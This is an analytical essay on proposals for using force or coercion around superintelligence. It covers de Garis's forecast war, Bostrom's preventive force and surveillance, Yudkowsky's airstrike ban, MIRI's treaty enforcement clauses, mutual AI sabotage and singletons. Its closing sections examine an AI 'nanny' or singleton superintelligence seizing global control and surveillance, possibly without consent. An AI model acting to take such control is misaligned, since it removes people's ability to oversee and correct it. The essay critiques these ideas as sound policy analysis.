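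In *Why Transhumanism Is Unrealistic and Immoral* (Humanize, 2024), the bioethicist Wesley J. Smith, who likes Istvan personally, condemned the passage. He complained that no other transhumanist had objected to it, and that the two published responses discussed only whether Istvan was too pessimistic. Transhumanists had criticised the novel much more readily eleven years earlier.

By early 2026 Istvan wanted to stop superintelligence. He was running for governor of California, and in Liron Shapira's *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence* he put the chance that AI kills most people at 50 per cent, probably within a decade. He still favours AI that people can use or merge with, but said he would look at "every single angle" to prevent a superintelligence, at least for now. He would prefer treaties, but on whether it would happen peacefully he said "Almost certainly not".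 He speculated that a world war might break out over control of AI, adding that he wasn't calling this a good idea. His 2026 remarks on war are therefore a forecast, unlike the 2024 passage. In 2013 he thought religious opponents were the great danger to his life, but he now thinks that danger comes from some of the people building the technology.

### "Whatever it takes, within reason"

The science fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Michael Anissimov, a futurist blogger, replied that he and others would do "whatever it takes, within reason, to get a positive Singularity", and that governments would not stop them. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, argued that the supposed necessity of reaching the goal would come to define what counts as "within reason", and that the phrase would soon mean "by any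 means necessary", as it had for the Communists.

Anissimov's example was moving to another country if one government shut the research down. Moving is neither violent nor coercive, and it makes violence less necessary, since nobody has to overthrow a government whose laws they can escape by leaving. The New Atlantis went rather quickly from this example to talk of totalitarianism.

Its objection works better as a warning about limits that depend on the value of the goal. If "reasonable" means in proportion to that value, then a goal of enormous value makes almost anything reasonable, for the same reason that large stakes can overwhelm a moral threshold. Istvan's 2024 test has this fault, because it measures how reasonable an act is by how much it speeds up life extension. A limit set independently of the goal, such as "whatever it takes, short of hurting anyone," avoids the fault because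 it doesn't move when the goal becomes more attractive.

### De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis forecasts a war that could start even if both sides think they are defending themselves. In his forecast, Cosmists want to build godlike machines, which he calls "artilects", and Terrans want to forbid them. Prisco thinks Istvan's novel is probably the first to deal with this scenario. In the novel, one man's decision turns a defensive war into a conquest.

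The Terrans in de Garis's 2008 paper would accept killing a few million Cosmists because they fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. They believe artilects' behaviour will be too complex to predict, since engineers will build them by a process like evolution. They also believe they must attack before artilects exist, because artilects would easily defeat them. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. As Cyborgs become more common, the Terrans decide they have less time left and attack sooner.

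De Garis expects the Terrans to seize control of a world government and begin a purge that kills millions, "or at least that is the Terran plan". He expects the Cosmists, who will have followed the Terrans' arguments for years and armed themselves, to respond quickly, starting a war that kills billions.

If he is right about how the Cosmists would respond, the Terrans' calculation leaves out most of the deaths. A first strike that kills 4 million of 8 billion people breaks even in expected lives if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, but a war that kills 4 billion has to lower it by 50 points. The Terrans can justify the first strike in their own terms only if they expect the Cosmists not to strike back effectively, or think extinction is very likely without a war.

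De Garis leans towards the Cosmists. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) he said that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran, but that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than the extinction of humanity. He said a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, whereas he was raising the alarm so that people could still choose to prevent artilects from being built. But he also wrote that he saw "no way out" of the war, which is hard to reconcile with people still having that choice.

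The evidence for the forecast is thin. De Garis extends a graph of deaths in major wars, from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and gets billions by late this century. Even if the trend held, it would only indicate how many people a great war might kill, not whether one will happen or what it will be about. He also reports that audiences at his talks split roughly evenly when he asks whether humanity should build artilects, and he thinks this will make the conflict more bitter. But he says most people are ambivalent, and a show of hands at a talk is weak evidence that people would join a purge.

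The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme. According to *Hugo de Garis*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci describes the forecast as a religious apocalyptic scenario. The description fits the forecast's godlike beings and final battle, but a forecast that resembles a religious story can still come true. A better objection is that de Garis assumes the middle ground will disappear. People could also regulate artilects, delay them or allow only some kinds, and most ambivalent people would presumably prefer one of these to a war.

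### How fear could start the war

De Garis's most useful idea is that each side prepares because it expects the other to attack. A simple game shows how this could lead to war even if neither side wants one. Each side either waits or strikes, and a higher number means a better result for that side. The Cosmists' result comes first in each cell.

| | Terrans wait | Terrans strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosmists wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
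| **Cosmists strike** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is reasonable. Each side does best under peace, next best if it strikes alone, worse if both strike, and worst if it waits while the other strikes.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side strikes. Waiting gives an average result of 3(1 − *p*), and striking gives 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 2 − *p*. Striking is better when

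2 − *p* > 3 − 3*p*, or *p* > 1/2.

So a side should strike only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to strike. If both expect peace, they wait and get 3 each, but if both expect an attack, they strike and get 1 each, with each side's attack confirming what the other expected.

The chance of an attack can reach 50 per cent without much hostility. Suppose the Cosmists think there is a 20 per cent chance that fanatics lead the Terrans and will attack whatever happens. If moderates lead the Terrans, the Cosmists think there is a 50 per cent chance that they are frightened enough to strike first. The total chance of an attack is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, so the Cosmists should strike. The Terrans may reason in the same way about the Cosmists. There would then be a war even if both sides had moderate leaders who wanted peace.

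Reassurance can prevent this without making anyone kinder. If the Cosmists come to think that moderate Terrans are only 25 per cent likely to panic, the total falls to 0.4 and they should wait, even though they are as worried about fanatics as before. But a promise of peace is weak evidence, because a side planning to strike would also make one to get its victim to wait. Letting the other side inspect your weapons, or giving up weapons useful only in a surprise attack, is more convincing because it would put an attacker at a disadvantage.

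Better protection also reduces the incentive to strike first. If the victim of a surprise attack gets 0.5 instead of 0, striking first is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. If the victim gets 1, the same as in a war where both strike, it is never the better choice. Transhumania was even safer than that after it defeated the navies, so fear cannot excuse Knights's conquest.

All this assumes that each side has a single decision-maker, but real movements have fringe groups that may act on their own. If a camp contained 1,000 small groups, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. That is above the threshold in the game, but an attack by one small group is not a first strike by the whole camp. Leaders who treat it as one could start a war that almost nobody on the other side wanted.

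The closing time window is harder to deal with. Besides a Cosmist attack, the Terrans fear that waiting will end with artilects that kill everyone, so peace may be worth less than 3 to them. If it is worth 2.5, they should strike once they think a Cosmist attack is more than one-third likely. If it is worth less than 2, they should strike even if they are certain the Cosmists will wait. The Cosmists can work this out, and will then want to strike first, although they would have preferred peace.

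Promises not to attack are useless at that point, because the Terrans need reassurance about the machines. De Garis doubts that anyone could give it. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he thinks people can find out how a brain-like machine of human-level intelligence behaves only by running it, and by then it may be too late. He expects Terran politicians to reject anything the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to make advanced AI friendly, tells them. But the Terrans would not have to trust a finished artilect if both sides agreed to stop well short of building one and each could check that the other had stopped. Waiting would then no longer bring the danger closer, so the Terrans would lose their reason to strike early.

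## Force by states to stop dangerous AI projects

De Garis's two camps could avoid their war by agreeing to stop well short of building artilects and checking that the other side complies. If real states made such an agreement, they would have to decide what to do about a country that broke it or refused to sign. Several people who fear dangerous technologies think other states should be ready to use force against such a country as a last resort. The best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, strongly opposes violence by individuals.

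### Bostrom on force as a last resort

Bostrom defended such force in 2002 with an example about nanotechnology. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that can make almost any structure atom by atom. Assemblers could make tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and in the example these robots are much easier to build than any defence against them. Designs for the robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Sooner or later, a hostile government or a lone psychopath would release the robots.

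Bostrom wanted states to limit and monitor assemblers until a defence was ready. He wanted them to press reluctant countries to join and, if persuasion failed, to threaten or use force. He thought the need to prevent human extinction overrode the usual ban on violating another country's sovereignty. In his view, a state that went ahead with assemblers without adequate regulation would be committing aggression even if it had attacked nobody, because this would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

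He also argued that the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the offending country, many of whom would have had no say in what their leaders did. He wanted democracies to debate the question early because they might otherwise wait for a demonstration of the danger, which might kill everyone.

Most of this force would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, as Bostrom called it, because the disaster might be years away and somebody other than the target might cause it. His argument is persuasive largely because his example stipulates everything that would be hard to find out. The reader knows that the robots would work and that no defence will be ready in time. People disagree about all the corresponding facts for AI. Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, since it could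 help with other dangers, although he warned that it had dangers of its own. Some of his readers now want states to stop its development by force.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the problem more general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, nuclear physics would have produced a black ball if it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

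The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy everything even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

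Bostrom thinks a world that could survive any likely black ball would need extremely effective preventive policing inside states and strong global governance between them. Policing could catch a terrorist with a home-made bomb, but it would not help if a new weapon, perhaps based on AI, gave governments a strong reason to strike each other first. Better policing might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

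Bostrom clearly knows that his picture of thorough policing is alarming. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day, and officers send a drone or a police unit if somebody does anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If a state refused to protect the world from a black ball of this kind, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, he would compare it to a failed state that shelters pirates, and he thinks a global institution could compel it to comply.

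Bostrom does not say that anyone should build this system, and he regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance or world government, but warns readers not to infer that they are small. He concludes, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. A government strong enough to stop every black ball could also block improvements.

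### Yudkowsky's ban and the threat behind it

Yudkowsky applied the idea of last-resort force to AI. In *Time* in 2023, he asked governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for armies. If a country outside such an agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs, a passage preserved in a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

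Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The objection is serious, but the headline leaves out his reason. He was comparing nuclear war, which some people would probably survive, with a machine that he expects to kill everybody.

A LessWrong reader responding to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said that people's view of the proposal depended on the probability of catastrophe. At 1 per cent most people would call it deranged, and at 50 per cent they would want to smash the machines themselves. Suppose that a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, which is 5 million deaths on average. Suppose also that the data centre has a 1 per cent chance of producing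 a superintelligence that nobody else would have built. If that superintelligence would be 50 per cent likely to kill all 8 billion people, the strike prevents 40 million deaths on average, but if it would be 1 per cent likely to do so, the strike prevents only 800,000. Whether the strike saves lives overall therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, as the reader suggested, but it depends just as much on whether this data centre would have produced one.

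Yudkowsky gave a fuller argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in April 2026 after the attack on Sam Altman's home. He argues that who should make the rules for a product depends on whom it can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave it to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make different laws and people can choose where to live. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in Brazil, so Brazilians can't protect themselves by banning it at home.

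A ban therefore has to hold everywhere. Closing one company or one country's laboratories would send the chips and researchers elsewhere, and stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly postpone the same disaster rather than save 5 per cent of the people. Yudkowsky concludes that private violence couldn't enforce such a ban, and that only states acting together could apply force widely and reliably enough.

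Yudkowsky's case also rests on a distinction, which opens the essay, between the force used by a well-run state and the force used by a bandit. As a child he read P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because a person who refuses to pay, refuses the fine and then runs from jail will eventually be shot. Yudkowsky still accepts that governments rest on force, but in a well-run state people know they can pay their taxes and not get shot. The force comes from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn, and it is supposed to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", a protection that a bandit's victim lacks. He admits that predictable force can still be very unjust, as when a lord takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest.

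This is why Yudkowsky wants governments to state the threat plainly. He imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks the United States and China should tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for its leaders, but he would still go ahead with the strike even if it might.

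Yudkowsky says many wars started because someone didn't foresee what would lead another country to use force. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite language for weakness, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Polish example is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because plainer language does little to deter a leader who understands a threat but doesn't believe it. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, kept assuring him that the British were bluffing.

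A little algebra shows what a threat has to achieve. Suppose a government would gain *G* by finishing its AI project and lose *L* if other states destroyed its data centre. Let *q* be the chance that they attack if it builds, and *f* the chance that they attack by mistake if it obeys. Building is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, and obeying is worth −*fL*. The government does better to obey when

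*q* > (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10, *L* is 30 and nobody attacks by mistake, the government should obey once it thinks an attack is more than 25 per cent likely if it refuses. If a government that obeys still has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked by mistake, the figure rises to 32.5 per cent. Mistaken attacks therefore make the threat less effective, as well as killing innocent people.

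The gain, *G*, matters even more. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world might put *G* at 90, and would build unless it thought an attack more than 75 per cent likely. One that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would not build it even without a threat. The threat therefore has to work on the leaders who are least afraid of AI, who are also the hardest to deter.

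### What Yudkowsky did and did not say

In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote about states enforcing an international ban. Critics often say that he called for "bombing datacenters", but he did not use those words in the article and calls the quotation a fabrication. He says the passage plainly did not mean a man with a truck bomb attacking one data centre while all the others kept running.

The proposal is controversial even when quoted accurately. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that it goes well beyond a treaty with penalties for its members, because it would permit attacks on countries that never signed. Yudkowsky's comparison with taxes is less convincing for those countries. A taxpayer in a democracy can at least vote for different taxes, whereas a country outside the agreement would have to obey a rule that other countries made.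 That country could predict the force and avoid it, but this alone doesn't give anyone the right to use force against it.

Other critics say that he proposed "nuking datacenters". He denies this too, writing that a conventional missile would be enough and calling the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs since the Second World War. He once came closer to such a proposal in an unscripted remark, wondering how the world might reach the point where the United States and China signed a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. He later withdrew the remark and apologised, explaining that he had been picturing a world that had already survived, not recommending a policy. Since then, he has held that states should risk another country's use of nuclear weapons if they must, but should not use their own.

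### The enforcement clauses of the draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has tried to write such a ban as a legal text. An early version of the clause on force appeared as *Article XII* of a model treaty, published online with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Four MIRI staff members then wrote a full draft with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). When they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement.

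The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council.

A member that suspects another of cheating files a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then approve an inspection, and the host has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

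Under the agreement, any member with "credible evidence" that a state or group is working towards superintelligence may act against it, whether or not the target belongs to the agreement. The permitted actions include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish what it is attacking and why, say what would make it stop, and stop when that happens. It may not annex territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

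MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents these measures as a way to avoid war. It argues that frightened states may attack one another's AI projects even with a treaty, and that inspections, deadlines and agreed procedures would give them an alternative. This is a good argument for states that sign, because the rules are public, states can obey them, and there are several chances to discover that a suspicion is false before anyone attacks. These protections are weakest in an emergency, when the attacker can skip the earlier steps and is most likely to be wrong.

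The fixed limit also makes the trigger much clearer than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's, because training above it without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the builder intended. But the limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI estimates that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by that year. None of them endangered humanity's survival. One reason for a low limit is that better methods will let developers do more with the same computing power. Still, a state that bombed a data centre for slightly exceeding the limit would mostly be defending the rule, because the run itself would probably have been harmless. The draft requires attacks to be proportionate, but a court would have trouble deciding whether to weigh an attack against the danger of that one run or the danger of letting the ban collapse.

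Self-defence is also an awkward legal basis. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and extends that right to action that prevents superintelligence. A country that trains a model has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense. Members can agree among themselves to treat such strikes as lawful, but their agreement doesn't bind countries that refuse to join. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the signatories with former enemies who united against an urgent threat and calls them a defensive military coalition, a description the country under attack would probably reject.

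MIRI argues that a few holdouts would not ruin the ban, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter them. If so, states would rely mainly on supply controls, and strikes would be rare. Scher and colleagues cite force against the Iranian and Iraqi weapons programmes as precedents for strikes, but they say that a precedent shows only that states can take such a measure, not that it will succeed.

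### Who would control the enforcers

The draft gives its two leading members, the United States and China, a great deal of power. Council decisions need the agreement of every member, so either country could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. A country that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Members may still attack it afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. The LessWrong reader who thought everything came down to probabilities was worried about "GPU imperialism" in Yudkowsky's proposal (GPUs are the chips that AI runs on), but the phrase fits this part of the draft better.

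Scher and colleagues reply that no ban could work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that the Council could admit other countries. They are right, and the rivalry between the two would restrain either one when it accused the other. But it would not protect a weaker country that both wanted to punish. A fairer draft could let a panel of other states judge whether a strike was justified, though the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

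Some critics fear that any effective ban would need a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, and that states then slowed their spread without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency. Forbidding people to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre adds little to the restrictions they already live under. But as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think one such failure with superintelligence could end humanity, so their ban would have to be stricter than the nuclear controls used to argue that a ban need not be tyrannical.

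How strict inspections must be depends on the technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the monitoring threshold at the same rate, from clusters of 16 H100s today to a single H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the threshold would cover ordinary computers within about five years. Inspectors would then need something uncomfortably like Bostrom's freedom tags, at least for computers.

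This is why the draft also restricts research that would make training cheaper. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they would rather watch the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who can do this work than everyone who owns a computer. They also argue that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny than the ban, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a fair reason to prefer the ban to the race, but it doesn't show that milder regulation would be worse than the ban.

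The ban could also last too long. One participant in a discussion of *New Report*, a LessWrong post announcing the draft, complained that the draft has no exit plan, and another replied that its governing body can change the rules. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But loosening the rules would require consensus in the Council, so either leading power could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. A country that then left to build a safe superintelligence would risk an attack.

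### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

The sabotage threats that Hendrycks and Khoja defend come from an earlier proposal that needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear that it might lose control of the machine and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it finishes, and since every government can foresee this, none will dare to start.

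Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They think states will break treaties that are not backed by force.

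MIRI's draft largely meets that last complaint, since it includes both inspections and threats. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to clarify the escalation ladder, allow some inspections, keep data centres away from cities and reach formal understandings not to fortify them. With these measures, MAIM would look much like a treaty. The main differences are who may use force and what a state can do to avoid it.

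| | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **What may trigger force** | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, including unauthorised training above a fixed limit | A rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk |
| **Who decides** | The attacking state, with a review by the Council afterwards | Each rival for itself |
| **How to stay safe** | Obey the limits and admit inspectors | Make no bid for dominance, and convince every rival of this |
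| **Openness** | The attacker publishes its reasons | Rivals know the ladder, but some sabotage is secret |
| **AI development** | Largely stops | Continues short of a bid for dominance |

MAIM would be much quicker to set up, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the great powers' situation. But a state is safe only if none of its rivals misjudges it. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that an innocent project is a bid for dominance. The project then has about a 23 per cent chance of being sabotaged that year. With the earlier figures of 10 for the gain and 30 for the loss, a government would obey only if it thought building carried more than about a 42 per cent chance of attack, compared with 25 per cent if nobody made mistakes. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might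 one day carry them out without revealing a rival's secrets.

Letting development continue makes mistakes more dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a system that could do research on its own, because nobody can reliably predict when one will appear. Under MAIM, states could keep working up to that point, and rivals might have only weeks to decide whether a state had passed it. The red line Hendrycks and Khoja later named makes the rule clearer but does not give rivals more time.

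*Against racing to AGI (2025)* agrees that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage harder over time. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Yet they also want companies to protect their models much better against theft by terrorists. Many measures that keep terrorists out would also keep out a rival's saboteurs, so achieving one aim could undermine the other.

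MAIM also does poorly on Yudkowsky's test of whether force is predictable. A state that quietly ruins a rival's training run doesn't announce a rule, explain how the rival broke it or let anyone review what it did. The rival may not know it was attacked. A government might still prefer sabotage to an air strike because sabotage kills nobody.

### Lawless states and the case of Charles I

Covert sabotage shows that states can use unpredictable force. Conversely, a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that bodies outside the government's control can act by known rules. The reader said the English Parliament's fight against Charles I in the 1640s was justified by its loyalty to norms that the king was breaking, not by its place in the state. The reader added that some governments stay in power by preventing people from trusting one another, and that their violence tends to be capricious.

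Yudkowsky had limited his claim about predictable force to a well-functioning state, so he can agree with much of this. He doesn't give a lawless government special permission just because it is a government. But Parliament is an odd example of a non-state body, because it had made laws and voted taxes for centuries and was much closer to a rival government than to a group of private citizens. Its side also didn't keep to the rules for long. In December 1648 the army expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members set up the court that condemned him. Oliver Cromwell dissolved what was left of Parliament within five years.

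The objection shows that Yudkowsky needs two separate arguments, one about predictability and one about reach. Predictability explains why people fear lawful force less than a stranger with a petrol bomb, but a disciplined movement might also be predictable. Such a movement couldn't enforce a ban in every country at once, however. Yudkowsky's preference for states therefore depends mostly on their reach, and a single state acting alone may not have enough reach either. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre without any agreement, China could rebuild it, and American companies could still build the same thing.

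## Securing the transition through one decisive act or one controlling power

A state that destroys a rival's data centre may have to do it again once the rival rebuilds. Other proposals try to avoid repeated attacks by coercing everybody once, or by setting up a single power so strong that resistance would be pointless. Their supporters usually hope for little or no bloodshed, because a power that nobody can beat would rarely have to hurt anyone.

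### A single power at the top

The supreme power that Bostrom calls a singleton would also control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) explains that it could be a democratic world republic as well as a tyranny, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced so few background rules that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom also counts a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code, everyone else loses by staying out, so it could spread across the world without military force.

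Who gets coerced therefore depends on the kind of singleton. A world state would coerce everyone through its laws, much as states do now. Under the moral code, only holdouts would face pressure. Another of Bostrom's routes is for all advanced cultures to come to share the same values, in which case nobody would need to be coerced.

Bostrom's main reason for wanting a good singleton is that it could solve problems that rival powers can't, such as arms races with new weapons. His main worry is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a country ruins its economy today, other countries may overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would help people under a bad singleton, which might last forever if it could use surveillance and mind control to stop any opposition from forming. Bostrom predicts that life from Earth will probably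 form a singleton eventually, but says it could be good, bad or neutral.

He also warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky while its opponents still have significant power. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, describes the same danger for military readers. An AI singleton might end war, or might start one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build their own. Bostrom's definition excludes a power that rivals can still seriously threaten, so the promised peace would begin only after the most dangerous period.

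### A singleton with an end date

Goertzel's AI Nanny is a singleton that is supposed to give up its power. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he compared an "AI Big Brother", a dictator that would keep humanity stable, with an "AI Buddha" that would improve itself freely while promoting happiness, growth and choice. He tentatively preferred the Buddha. By the time of *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards a temporary version of the dictator.

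The nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it the goals of helping end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and of blocking any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. They would also give it strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give up control within 200 years.

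Goertzel argues for it from five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. Ever smaller and less skilled groups will be able to do ever more damage.
3. Humans will become less and less able to watch for this and prevent it.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably launch a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

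The fifth premise is why the nanny has to give up control, and the fourth is the most doubtful. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think that programming a safe nanny would first require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by saying that the nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. That makes the task easier, but he admits that stating the nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replies only "Oops" when he imagines somebody discovering a fatal flaw just after the nanny has taken over.

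The retirement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Goertzel's nanny would hand the world to a more intelligent AI, whereas a human nanny leaves once the children have grown up and can run their own lives. He would have researchers wait the full 200 years even if they worked out how to launch a good singularity after 20, and he suggests starting the nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody had worked it out by the end. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity for ever. The builders would choose the end date, and the people living under the nanny would have no obvious way to bring it forward.

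The inhibition about majorities gives them little protection. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the nanny could do something that 5 billion out of 8 billion people opposed. The inhibition also can't apply to the takeover, because the nanny isn't running yet. Goertzel thinks either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate, or somebody would have to install the nanny "without asking everybody else's permission". He finds both conceivable. He accepts the complaint that all this is odious, but replies that government is also odious and apparently necessary.

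Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, came to a similar conclusion two years before attacking longtermism in *Current Affairs*. Torres starts from the same fear of small groups with enormous destructive power. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres points out that the spread of this power also weakens states' ability to enforce their laws. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton", run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract".

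This arrangement probably lacks two things that the word "contract" suggests: people's consent, and a ruler that loses its authority if it breaks the terms. Torres feared one person with a terrible weapon, so the supersingleton could hardly exempt people who refused to sign. It would have to coerce everyone, governments included, for as long as such weapons were possible. If it broke the terms, nobody would be strong enough to enforce them.

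### One act that changes the odds

A pivotal act is supposed to secure the transition without anyone staying in charge. In *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be well worth doing but would not count. He keeps the definition strict because researchers would otherwise be tempted to call their ordinary work pivotal.

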